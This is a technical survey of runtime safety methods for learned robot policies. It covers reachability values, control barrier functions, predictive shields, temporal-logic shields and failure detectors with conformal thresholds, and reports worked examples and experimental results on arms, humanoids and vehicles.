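The state is therefore unsafe, although the wall is still two cells away. At d = 3 the final value is 0 and the robot just manages to stop. Now suppose the floor is slippery, and the robot may slide one extra cell in any step in which it moves. Braking then takes five cells instead of three, and the value at d = 3 falls to −2.

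Once further steps no longer change the values, Ω* consists of all states with V(x) ≥ 0. The best safety policy, π*(x), takes the action that attains the maximum in each state. V and π* together give a *switching filter*, which executes the task policy's action if V will be at least 0 in the next state under every disturbance, and executes π*(x) otherwise.

### Chatter at the boundary

The switching filter does nothing until the last possible moment and then replaces the action completely. If the task policy keeps steering the robot out of the safe set, the filter overrides it, the robot moves slightly inwards, and the policy regains control and steers it outwards again. The motor commands can then jump rapidly between extremes, which engineers call *chatter*.

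Wabersich and colleagues tested switching filters on a simulated pendulum by requesting full torque in alternating directions for six seconds. A filter based on a simple linear controller kept the pendulum within its limits, but its commands chattered. With the larger safe set from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the filter intervened less often and chattered less. Designers can also keep the safety policy in control for a minimum time after each switch, although a long minimum leaves the task policy little time in control. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a gentler filter that, at the boundary of the safe set, picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one.

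### Why exact computation stops at about six variables

The standard method stores V on a grid that covers all combinations of the state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values and six need a trillion, or 4 terabytes at four bytes per value. Each further variable multiplies the total by 100. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) puts it at fewer than five.

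Below that limit, faster hardware now lets engineers recompute V while the robot runs. They used to compute it once, over minutes or hours, and look up values during operation, so the values became wrong if the floor or the load changed. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, recompute V continuously on a workstation graphics processor, 112 times per second for a pursuit problem with three variables and 61 times per second for one with four. The four-variable rate depends on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable. With 51 points, one computation took 0.22 seconds, too long for a fast control loop.

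Weekly and Bayen propose their solver as a guard for vision-language-action models, but have not yet measured its performance as a safety filter on a robot in changing conditions. They also state that the exponential growth remains. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so even a grid with 31 points per variable would require about 8 × 10²⁰ values. Exact computation therefore suits simplified descriptions, such as the position, heading and speed of a mobile base. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate V, but this loses the guarantee unless something else checks the result.

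### Limiting the approach to the boundary

Barrier functions make it unnecessary to compute the maximal safe set. The designer instead proposes a smaller set, described by a function h(x) that is non-negative inside it, and shows that the robot can stay there. If h is smooth and has a non-zero slope at the boundary, the robot stays in the set exactly if h is not decreasing whenever h = 0 (Mitio Nagumo's theorem, 1942). This condition restricts the robot only at the boundary, so a filter based on it alone is as abrupt as the switching filter.

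A *control barrier function* also restricts the robot inside the set. The action must satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive number chosen by the designer. Far inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. It must fall more and more slowly as the robot nears the boundary, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h never becomes negative. The function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if, in every state of the set, the motors can produce at least one action that satisfies the inequality.

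In most robot models the effect of a command is proportional to its size, ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u. The inequality is then linear in u, so a flat plane separates the permitted actions from the forbidden ones. The filter finds the permitted action nearest to the task policy's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −γ h(x) and the limits of the motors.

This is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. The filter leaves a permitted proposal unchanged. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

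On Wabersich and colleagues' pendulum, a barrier filter eliminated the chatter, and its output jumped only where the requested torque jumped. But its safe set, an ellipse chosen by hand, was notably smaller than the one from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The two methods can also be combined. Where the reachability value function V is smooth, it is a valid barrier function for the maximal safe set. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a modified value function that, like a barrier function, is allowed to decrease far from the boundary.

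### A robot that approaches a wall

Suppose a robot is at distance d from a wall and can set its speed u towards the wall directly. Take h = d and γ = 2 per second. The distance shrinks at the rate u, so ḣ = −u, and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ 2d.

At 0.5 m from the wall, the task policy outputs a speed of 1.5 m/s. The limit at that distance is 1.0 m/s, so the filter reduces the speed to 1.0 m/s. It would leave an output of 0.8 m/s unchanged. If the policy keeps outputting 1.5 m/s, the robot slows as it gets closer. It is 6.8 cm from the wall after one second and 0.9 cm after two, and it never reaches the wall.

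The filter starts altering a request for 1.5 m/s at a distance of 0.75 m. With γ = 6, it would start at 0.25 m. A larger γ therefore delays the filter's intervention but requires sharper braking later.

The formula assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a real filter updates at intervals. At 0.5 m from the wall it permits 1.0 m/s, so the robot would hit the wall if the next update came more than half a second later. Control loops that run hundreds of times per second easily update soon enough in this example. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the version for digital controllers, h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k), which lets h shrink by at most a fraction γ per step.

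### When the robot cannot change speed at once

Real robots have mass, and their motors can change speed only gradually. Suppose this robot can brake at no more than b = 1 m/s² and approaches at v = 1.5 m/s. The rule u ≤ 2d doesn't require it to slow down until it is 0.75 m from the wall, but it needs v²/(2b) = 1.125 m to stop. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from that point, it hits the wall at 0.87 m/s.

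The mathematics also shows that h = d is the wrong function. The command is now an acceleration a, which does not appear in ḣ = −v. The present command can't change how fast the distance is shrinking at this instant, so the filter can't use the inequality to choose a command. Engineers say h has *relative degree two*, because the command first appears in its second derivative. According to *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025), this is common in mechanical systems, where safety limits apply to positions and motors produce forces.

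Subtracting the stopping distance repairs the rule:

h = d − v²/(2b).

Now h ≥ 0 means that the robot can still stop in time. While it moves towards the wall, ḣ = −v − (v/b)a, which does contain the command. Under full braking, a = −b and ḣ = 0, so the barrier condition holds everywhere in the set and the motors can always satisfy it. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) derives the same function from a backup policy of braking, and the Hamilton-Jacobi value of a robot moving towards the wall is the same too. Rearranging the condition gives the acceleration limit

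a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

With γ = 2 and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot may hold its speed until it is 1.875 m from the wall. At that speed, it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more when it is 1.5 m away, and at the full 1 m/s² when it is 1.125 m away. The filter therefore applies the brakes gradually and early enough to stop before the wall. For moving obstacles, *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses the speed of approach relative to the obstacle and adds a fixed margin.

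### Tests on a robot arm and a humanoid

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, put a barrier filter around policies trained by reinforcement learning. At each control step, a quadratic program chooses the accelerations of all joints. It enforces limits on joint angle, speed and torque, and keeps the robot's parts from colliding with one another. For an upper limit q₊ on a joint angle q, the filter requires

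q̈ ≤ −λq̇ + (λ²/4ζ²)(q₊ − q),

where λ sets how quickly the joint may approach its limit and ζ, at least 1, adds damping. A joint that is near its limit and moving towards it must decelerate. The tests did not include people or outside obstacles.

The "nearest" permitted action depends on how designers measure distance, so Muraccioli and colleagues tried two versions. One stays close to the torques that the policy's command would produce, and the other stays close to the resulting accelerations. The acceleration version relies more on the model of the robot's mass and inertia. On the real humanoid, the torque version changed the policy's torques by 2.6 N·m on average, and the acceleration version changed them by 12.4 N·m.

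The first robot was a Kinova Gen3 arm with seven joints. Its policy, which moves the hand to a target, was publicly available and had no safety training. In normal use, the filter changed the hand's path by no more than a statistical tolerance of 0.5 mm. The researchers then started the arm from a posture absent from the policy's training. Without the filter, a joint exceeded its limit and the arm's built-in protection shut it down. With either version of the filter, the arm stayed within its limits.

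The second robot was a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking policy already had safety training, in which violating the limits on joint angle, torque or ankle collisions could end an attempt early. The policy ran at 40 Hz and the filter at 400 Hz, and each filter cycle took about 0.35 ms on average. The table gives violations per second on the real robot.

| Limit | Policy alone | Torque version | Acceleration version |
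|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint angle | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10.04** | **0.80** | **1.32** |

Total violations fell by 92% with the torque version, but nearly all of that reduction was in torque, which a much simpler program could limit by capping each command. Joint-speed violations fell by about a quarter with the torque version and rose with the acceleration version. In simulation, where the model matched the robot, both versions eliminated all violations.

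In another simulated test, the humanoid had to walk fast, using a policy trained with smaller margins between the ankles. Each controller had 200 attempts, which ended with a fall, a safety violation or the 60-second limit. Without the filter, 84% of attempts ended when a joint exceeded its limit and 16% when the robot collided with itself, after a median of 2.59 seconds. Capping the torques made no difference. With the filter, every attempt ended in a fall instead of a violation, and the median rose to 2.96 seconds for the acceleration version and 3.10 for the torque version.

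The filter had met its constraints, none of which required the robot to stay upright. Its guarantee covers only the failure set that the designers specified. For a person next to the robot, a fall could be worse than a joint that turns a few degrees too far.

### Errors in the model

The barrier condition uses a model to predict how h will change. If the robot brakes less effectively than the model predicts, as it might on a wet floor, it can hit the wall even if the filter's calculations are correct.

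*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, the robot stays within a somewhat larger set than the intended one. In the first wall example, suppose the robot obeys u ≤ 2d but drifts towards the wall up to 0.1 m/s faster than commanded. It can then go as far as d = −0.1/2, which is 5 cm past the boundary. In general, the excess is at most the error in ḣ divided by γ. The designer can compensate by moving the boundary 5 cm away from the wall, but this reduces the robot's usable space and requires a known limit on the error.

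Muraccioli and colleagues derive a bound of this form for joint speeds and find it consistent with their hardware results. The mass in the official model of the H1 differed from the real robot's mass by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. They corrected the model as far as they could and added an *observer*, a program that estimates unexplained forces from the robot's motion. The estimate lags when a foot hits the ground, and they consider this lag a likely cause of the remaining speed violations.

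Knoedler and colleagues instead design the barrier function to account for the error. They treat the error as a disturbance of limited size and require safety in the worst case, as in the Hamilton-Jacobi game. On a real quadcopter with an inaccurate model, their robust filter performed better than the non-robust version.

### When the constraints conflict

A robot usually has to satisfy many barrier conditions at once, and there may be no action that satisfies them all, even if each is valid alone. Suppose one barrier requires the robot near the wall to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, but a second forbids braking harder than 0.2 m/s² because someone is walking close behind it. The quadratic program then has no solution, so the guarantee lapses while the robot is close to both the wall and the person.

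A safety condition can conflict with a motor's limits in the same way. The joint-angle rule in the humanoid filter may require more deceleration than the permitted torque can produce. In the simulated fast-walking test, the program always had a solution. On rough ground, it had none in about 5% of cases for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two emergency responses: damping all joint motion, or returning control to the policy with capped torques. The choice made no significant difference to how long the robot stayed up, and neither response has a formal guarantee.

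Developers would rather know in advance where a solution exists. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that certify whole regions of states, but only for systems with linear dynamics, and a walking robot's dynamics are nonlinear. Another option is to rank the constraints, so that the filter relaxes a torque limit before a collision limit. Choosing the ranking is also a safety decision, because an overloaded motor may fail and cause a fall.

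### Safe but stuck

A filter that picks the nearest permitted action can also stop the robot permanently. Suppose an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its goal, and the task policy always commands motion straight toward the goal. As the robot gets close to the obstacle, the filter removes the part of the command that points at it. That is the whole command, so the robot stops, even though it could drive around the obstacle.

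*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that such resting points can be stable, in which case the robot returns to them after a small push. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) adds that a filtered robot may also circle forever or move ever farther away, even if the unfiltered controller would have reached its goal. A learned policy might escape if it outputs a different action, but the filter does not cause it to do so.

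These failures arise because the filter checks one action at a time. Wabersich and colleagues compared their filters with an ideal one that was given all future requests in advance. The ideal filter overrode the pendulum's controller only during the first 1.8 seconds, whereas the ordinary filters kept correcting it. Small corrections at each step can therefore add up to more interference than one early correction.

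### Finding a valid barrier function

The quadratic program is easy to solve once designers have a valid barrier function, but finding one is hard. Even a simple candidate, the distance to an obstacle, fails for a robot with mass. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) explains that a vehicle with limited actuators may be unable to stay inside an arbitrary set. When h has relative degree two, a standard approach is to place conditions on its second derivative, as the humanoid filter does, but *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* warns that the resulting functions are often invalid. Wabersich and colleagues call the search for barrier functions under actuator limits an open research question.

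Some developers use a barrier only while training a policy. *HULK* (2026) trains humanoids for forceful work this way and acknowledges that the deployed policy lacks the barrier's guarantee.

Knoedler and colleagues construct barrier functions while the robot runs. They take any controller, simulate what would happen if it took over now, and record the closest the robot would come to failure. If this controller keeps the robot safe, a safe course of action exists, so the recorded margin is a valid barrier function. The simulation must run long enough to include the most dangerous moment, which it does if the controller brings the robot to a safe stop within the simulated period. A poor controller makes the filter more restrictive but not less safe.

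The quadratic program relies on an estimate of how h responds to a change of speed. Because the simulation runs in separate time steps, the moment of closest approach usually falls between two of them, and using the worst simulated step instead makes that estimate badly wrong. Knoedler and colleagues reduce the error by fitting a smooth curve through the simulated points and using the curve's extreme value.

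## Checking that a safe way out remains: predictive filters and shields

Before executing an action, a robot can simulate what would follow from its current state and check that a safe way out would remain. It then doesn't need to store a safety value for every state on a huge grid, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, or search for a valid barrier function. However, it has to repeat the simulation and check at every control step.

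### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, describes the simplest version. It needs a model of the robot's motion, a fallback controller and a *terminal safe set*, in which engineers have shown that the fallback can keep the robot safe forever. A common choice is the set of states in which the robot stands still, clear of obstacles. *Model predictive shielding* then repeats four steps:

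1. The task policy proposes an action, and the shield uses the model to compute the state x′ that would follow.
2. From x′, the shield simulates the fallback controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the terminal safe set without entering the failure set, the real robot executes the proposed action.
4. If the simulated robot enters the failure set, or the N steps run out, the fallback controls the real robot instead.

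By the time the fallback takes over, an earlier check has confirmed that it works from the current state, so the recovery induction for runtime assurance applies. The robot seldom has to complete the fallback manoeuvre, because the task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposed actions passes the check. A running robot, for example, may slow down for a few steps and then resume its task.

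Bastani builds the fallback from a *recovery policy*, which brings the robot towards rest, and an *equilibrium policy*, which keeps it there. As in the black-box Simplex architecture, checks during operation allow the recovery policy to be a neural network. The equilibrium policy needs more care because a pole balanced upright, for example, topples at the slightest push. For the pole, Bastani uses a simple feedback controller and computes a region around the upright position from which it provably keeps the pole safe.

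He tested the shield on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. He had trained the task policy on runs of 200 steps. On runs of that length, the policy was safe without the shield, which only reduced the distance the cart travelled. On runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the policy visited were safe without the shield, but all were safe with it. A version of the shield without the recovery policy was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could not leave the terminal safe set.

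The basic fallback does not account for the robot's task. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a later variant, dynamic model predictive shielding, that searches for the fallback plan with the highest reward.

### When the model is not exact

Bastani's proof assumes that the model predicts the next state exactly. If the floor may be slippery, one simulated run is not enough. The shield can instead compute a *forward-reachable set*, which contains every state the robot could be in after a given number of steps. For a proposed action u, a fallback β and disturbances w from a limited set D, the sets are

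X₁ = { f(x, u, w) : w in D }

X_{k+1} = { f(z, β(z), w) : z in X_k, w in D }.

The shield approves u only if none of these sets touches the failure set and the last one lies entirely inside the terminal safe set.

The grid robot from the earlier example, which can change its speed by at most one cell per step, is eight cells from a wall and moving at three cells per step. The task policy proposes to keep that speed. According to the exact model, this would leave the robot five cells from the wall, and it could then brake over two more steps and stop with two cells to spare. On a slippery floor, it may slide one extra cell in each step in which it moves. Its distance from the wall could then be 4 or 5 cells after the proposed action, 1 to 3 cells after the first braking step, and −1 to 2 cells when it stops. Since −1 means a collision, the shield rejects the action. From nine cells away, the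 same action would pass.

A real robot has too many possible states to list, so the software encloses them in simple shapes. These shapes are usually larger than the true set, which makes the shield more conservative.

Some disturbances have no firm limit. For these, Hsu and colleagues describe a method by Bastani and Li that simulates a sample of disturbance sequences and derives a bound on the probability of failure. The model may also be learned from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model that gives a 99.99% confidence range for each prediction, and checks recovery against those ranges. Such guarantees allow for a small chance of failure even when every assumption holds.

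### Searching for an escape plan

Model predictive shielding tests one fallback and then accepts or rejects the action outright. A *predictive safety filter* searches for an escape plan and can adjust the action slightly. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_task‖²

over planned actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{H−1}, subject to the conditions that the plan obeys the model and the motor limits, avoids the failure set and ends in the terminal safe set.

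The robot executes only u₀ and then plans again. If the task policy's action leaves an escape plan, u₀ equals that action. Otherwise, u₀ is the nearest action that does. If the model is exact, a solution will also exist at the next step, because the robot can follow the rest of the old plan and then remain in the terminal safe set.

*Tube-based* filters extend this to bounded disturbances. A feedback controller keeps the real robot within a known distance of the plan, inside a tube around it. The optimisation enlarges the failure set by that distance, shrinks the terminal safe set, and reserves some motor power for corrections. For example, a robot 60 cm wide has 15 cm to spare on each side in a 90 cm doorway. If the controller can hold the robot within 8 cm of the plan, the plan may run up to 7 cm off centre. If the controller can only hold it within 16 cm, the filter finds no plan through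 the doorway, even though the robot would fit.

A disturbance larger than the assumed limit can leave the optimisation without a solution. The filter can then follow the rest of the last valid plan. Wabersich and colleagues describe an alternative that allows constraint violations but penalises them heavily. The optimisation then always returns an action, but the robot is not guaranteed to get back to safety.

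### Simulating compared with looking up stored values

Wabersich and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a pendulum. They computed the Hamilton-Jacobi values in about a minute on a laptop, and the filter then only had to look them up. A predictive filter that planned one second ahead, in 20 steps, needed no such table but took several orders of magnitude more computation while running. It changed the requested torques less than any other practical filter in the comparison and gave smooth commands, but when it planned only two steps ahead, it changed the torques more than any other.

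A model predictive shield becomes more practical than a stored grid of values for robots with more joints, such as a seven-joint arm, because the grid would be far too large to store. A shield with N = 100 that runs at 200 Hz simulates about 20,000 steps per second. Each step takes longer with a more complex model, but the number of steps doesn't grow with the number of variables. Bastani adds that the shield can treat a check that runs out of time as a failed one, so a slow computer makes the robot more cautious rather than unsafe.

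A predictive filter comes close to the least restrictive filter only if it has a long horizon, a large terminal safe set and, in model predictive shielding, a good fallback. It uses the current map, so the next check accounts for a chair that somebody has just moved. But engineers can find out whether a state is safe only by running the check from that state, whereas they can inspect a stored safe set before they deploy the robot.

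Like stored values, a simulation is only as accurate as the model and the state estimate. It also computes the robot's state only at separate time steps. At 1.5 m/s, the robot moves 15 cm in each 0.1 s step, so the check must also cover the movement between steps.

### Keeping a learned policy on its path

A filter that protects people can still make the robot fail at its task. Demonstrators normally record their data without a filter. If a barrier filter later pushes the arm sideways, away from a person's hand, the arm may end up where no demonstrator took it. The policy's next actions may then be poor even after the hand has gone. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this distribution shift in vision-language-action models and addresses it with more varied demonstrations.

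Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, 2025) leave the policy unchanged and restrict the filter instead. Their *path-consistent* filter can slow or stop the arm but never moves it off its planned path. It works with diffusion and flow-matching policies, which usually output a *chunk* of several consecutive actions. In hardware tests with a diffusion policy, each chunk had 16 actions, and the robot used the first six, 33 ms apart, before requesting a new one.

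The filter turns these actions into a series of joint positions and computes a fast trajectory through them that respects the joints' limits. Up to 1,000 times per second, it takes the next short piece of this trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path. It computes all the space the arm could occupy during this movement and all the space the person could reach, allowing for sensor delay, measurement error and limits on human speed and acceleration. If the two don't overlap, the arm executes the piece; otherwise, it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

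For tasks that involve touch, the filter tolerates an overlap if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The limits were 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm could trap, and 0.001 joules near the eye. Römer and colleagues gave the policy camera images and joint angles but no explicit speed measurements, so that braking would not disrupt the policy.

They compared the filter with a barrier filter in simulation and on a real arm. In simulation, a ball moved around the table during three standard tasks. The real arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area.

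| Filter | Success in simulation | Success in real sorting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 77% |
| Barrier function | 4% | 43% |
| Path-consistent, no contact allowed | 69% | 80% |

Each real sorting result comes from 30 attempts, so the gap between 77% and 80% is a single attempt. Plots of the arm's movements showed that the barrier filter pushed the arm into areas outside the training data, from which the policy struggled to recover. The path-consistent filter was also faster, taking 0.20 ms per check compared with 0.64 ms.

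Across sorting, taking a block from a person's hand and feeding, average success was 80% with the path-consistent filter and 79% without one. The arm never violated the safety condition with the filter, but without it did so in 56% of time steps and at least once in every attempt. A violation means that a harmful collision was possible, whether or not one occurred. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration. The comparison with the barrier filter covered only success and duration, so it shows how much each filter disrupts the task but not which protects people better.

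In simulation, a conventional controller without any filter succeeded in 91% of attempts. When Römer and colleagues converted the hand movements into joint trajectories, success fell to 70%, even before the filter did any braking. They attribute most of the loss to small errors in the conversion.

Planning from the whole chunk also mattered. When the filter handled each action separately, success in simulation was only 41%. *VLPSA* (2026) also treats a chunk as one trajectory, because the errors from separately filtered actions can accumulate until the robot no longer follows the policy's plan. It tracks the trajectory with a barrier filter, so the arm can still leave the path to avoid something.

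The path-consistent filter can't steer around obstacles. If a person leaves a box across the planned path, the arm stops in front of it and waits until the policy proposes another route. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

### Turning rules into a table of permitted actions

Some safety rules concern events and their order rather than distances. *Linear temporal logic* expresses these rules with operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). For example, G ¬(in doorway ∧ door shut) means the robot must never be in the doorway when the door is shut.

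In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) turn rules of this kind into a shield before the robot starts work. They also need an *abstraction*, a simplified model with a finite number of states that allows for everything the real surroundings might do. An algorithm combines the rules and the abstraction into a game in which the surroundings determine what happens and the robot chooses its actions. It finds the states from which the robot can obey the rules forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

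Suppose a delivery robot has to pass through an automatic door. The doorway is two steps long, and in each step the robot can wait or go forward. An open door may begin to close at any time. It then gives a warning and shuts two steps later. The method produces this table:

| Robot's position | Door open | Shuts in 2 steps | Shuts in 1 step | Shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Wait or go | Wait | Wait | Wait |
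| Near half of doorway | Wait or go | Go | No safe action | Rule broken |
| Far half of doorway | Wait or go | Wait or go | Go | Rule broken |

The most informative entry in the table is for a robot in the hall when the door will shut in two steps. Going forward would not break the rule immediately, because the door would still be open at the next step, but the robot would then need two steps to get clear and have only one. The table therefore forbids the move, so a robot that follows the table never reaches the cell with no safe action.

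The result depends heavily on the abstraction, which here assumes that the robot always advances when it tries to. If a person could block it for any length of time, no state in the doorway would be safe and the table would never let the robot enter. If the real door sometimes shuts after one step of warning, the table is wrong and the robot can be trapped. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, behaviour that contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the robot, and from then on the shield permits every action. Designers therefore need a separate response to a mismatch, such as an immediate stop.

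The shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the policy has chosen it. Replacement also works with a policy that developers can't retrain. A policy trained with such replacements can come to depend on them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres per second can flow in, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The combined game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. In a simulated driving task, a car that learned with a shield never crashed, while one without was still crashing at the end of training. These small examples are quick to solve, but the table's size grows with the number of states in the rule times the number in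 the abstraction, so it can become large when either is complex.

The method covers only rules whose violation can be detected at a definite moment. "Eventually deliver the parcel" doesn't qualify, because the robot could always deliver it later, and under the table above it may wait in the hall forever. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also handles goals. It tracks progress through a temporal-logic instruction and scores the policy's proposed actions by their predicted outcomes. It was tested in simulation and on a real robot. The predictions come from a learned model, so the scores guide the robot but lack the certainty of a solved game. Both methods need the rules to be written first, which language models can now do from ordinary instructions.

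### Checking that the mission is still possible

A vehicle can avoid collisions and still fail its mission, for example by skipping a required stop or using too much fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the look-ahead check to such failures. Its monitor simulates each high-level command for several steps. It rejects the command if the vehicle would come too close to a collision or the road edge, enter a restricted zone, or lose the ability to reach its remaining checkpoints and goal within its fuel budget. A fallback then slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane.

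In a driving simulator with faulty commands inserted, the predictive monitor raised mission success from 44% without a monitor to 73%, and cut the share of runs that entered a restricted zone from 31% to 15%. Each method had 108 runs. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety left success at 44% and detected none of the mission faults. A monitor that checked mission rules without looking ahead detected faults in 41% of runs, but success stayed at 44% because it often reacted after the mission had become hard to save. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning issued the commands, and the predictive monitor raised success from 28% to 75%.

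Success rose from 52% with one step of look-ahead to 72% with four, but only to 73% with eight. In runs without inserted faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 1% to 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far it looked ahead.

Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed runs. In all of them the fallback had taken over but the mission still failed, and 24 included a failure of basic driving safety. They conclude that the vehicle needs a stronger fallback. The algorithm also lacks the central check of model predictive shielding, because it simulates the proposed command over the whole horizon but never simulates the fallback. It can therefore approve a command that leads into dense traffic, where the fallback of slowing down and staying in lane no longer prevents a collision.

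## Detecting at runtime that a learned policy is failing

Safety filters and shields check a robot's actions against limits and rules written by people. A policy can respect all of them and still fail at its task. If the robot fetching the tea misses the cup and arrives at the armchair with nothing, it has hit nobody and broken no rule, so a filter would not intervene. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, shows simulated robots that missed a grasp and still went on to the placing movement. Conversely, a policy that is on course to deliver the right cup may swing the arm too close to someone's face.

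While the robot works, a *failure detector* estimates whether the policy is still on course to complete its task. At each step t, it computes a score sₜ from the observations and actions so far, and it raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold δ. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the detection time as the first such step, T = min{t : sₜ > δ}. A good score separates failed runs from successful ones early in the run.

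### Signals that a policy is in trouble

Many detectors measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. In *random network distillation*, developers freeze a network g with random weights and train another network f to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The two networks agree on similar observations and tend to differ on new ones, so the distance ‖f(o) − g(o)‖ can serve as a score for unfamiliarity. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a flow model that converts familiar observations into ordinary random noise. An unfamiliar observation produces a noise vector of unusual length.

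A policy may still succeed in an unfamiliar scene, such as a table with a new tablecloth. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested an older detector that measures how far an observation is from clusters of known observations. It raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs.

Disagreement among sampled actions is another signal of failure. A diffusion or flow-matching policy can generate many action chunks for the same camera image, and if they point in all directions, the policy has no clear course of action. Variance is a poor measure because it is also large when the samples split between two sensible routes around an obstacle. Römer and colleagues therefore sort the sampled hand positions into bins and compute the entropy, which stays low if the samples gather in a few places.

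Detectors can also check for inconsistency over time. Each new chunk overlaps in time with the previous one, and a large difference between the overlapping parts suggests that the policy keeps changing its plan. The best-known detector of this type, STAC, compares whole distributions of chunks. When Xu and colleagues ran it with 256 samples per step, each step took 1.45 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for their own score, so they left STAC out of their real-robot tests.

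Monitoring the activations inside a VLA may detect failures with much less computation. SAFE feeds the last layer's activations to a small network, which outputs a failure score in under a millisecond. Developers train this network on runs labelled as successes or failures, and they don't have to label when a run went wrong.

Finally, a separate model can judge the policy's progress. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) includes a test of a general vision-language model that received one video frame per second and descriptions of the task and its possible failures. Römer and colleagues object that such models notice errors only after the errors become visible. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to anticipate errors with a predictor that estimates the visual features a proposed action would produce and uses them to rate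 the risk of failure.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Whatever the signal, somebody has to choose the threshold. *Conformal calibration* does this with a proven limit on false alarms, and it needs no examples of failure. Developers collect n successful runs and record the highest score in each. For a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these n values, where

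k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and a limit of 5%, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

If a new successful run resembles the 99 calibration runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. A robot that completes 200 successful runs a day may therefore raise about 10 false alarms daily. The 5% limit applies to the average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, so an unlucky set of 99 runs can produce a true false alarm rate of 7% or 8%.

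A small calibration set rules out low limits. The surgical study used 19 runs per task and a limit of 5%, so k = 19 and the threshold was the largest score. A 5% limit requires at least 19 runs, and a 1% limit requires at least 99.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, for instance when the gripper makes contact. A single threshold must be set above the normal peaks, so it may miss failures at moments when scores are usually lower. SAFE and Xu and colleagues' detector, FAIL-Detect, instead use a threshold that varies over time, δₜ = μₜ + hₜ, where μₜ is the mean score of successful runs at step t and hₜ is a margin. They calibrate the margin so that a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α.

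The guarantee limits false alarms and covers only successful runs. A detector that gave every run a random score could meet a 5% limit on false alarms but would catch only about 5% of failures. To bound the rate of missed failures in the same way, developers would need a representative sample of failures, which is dangerous to collect and never complete.

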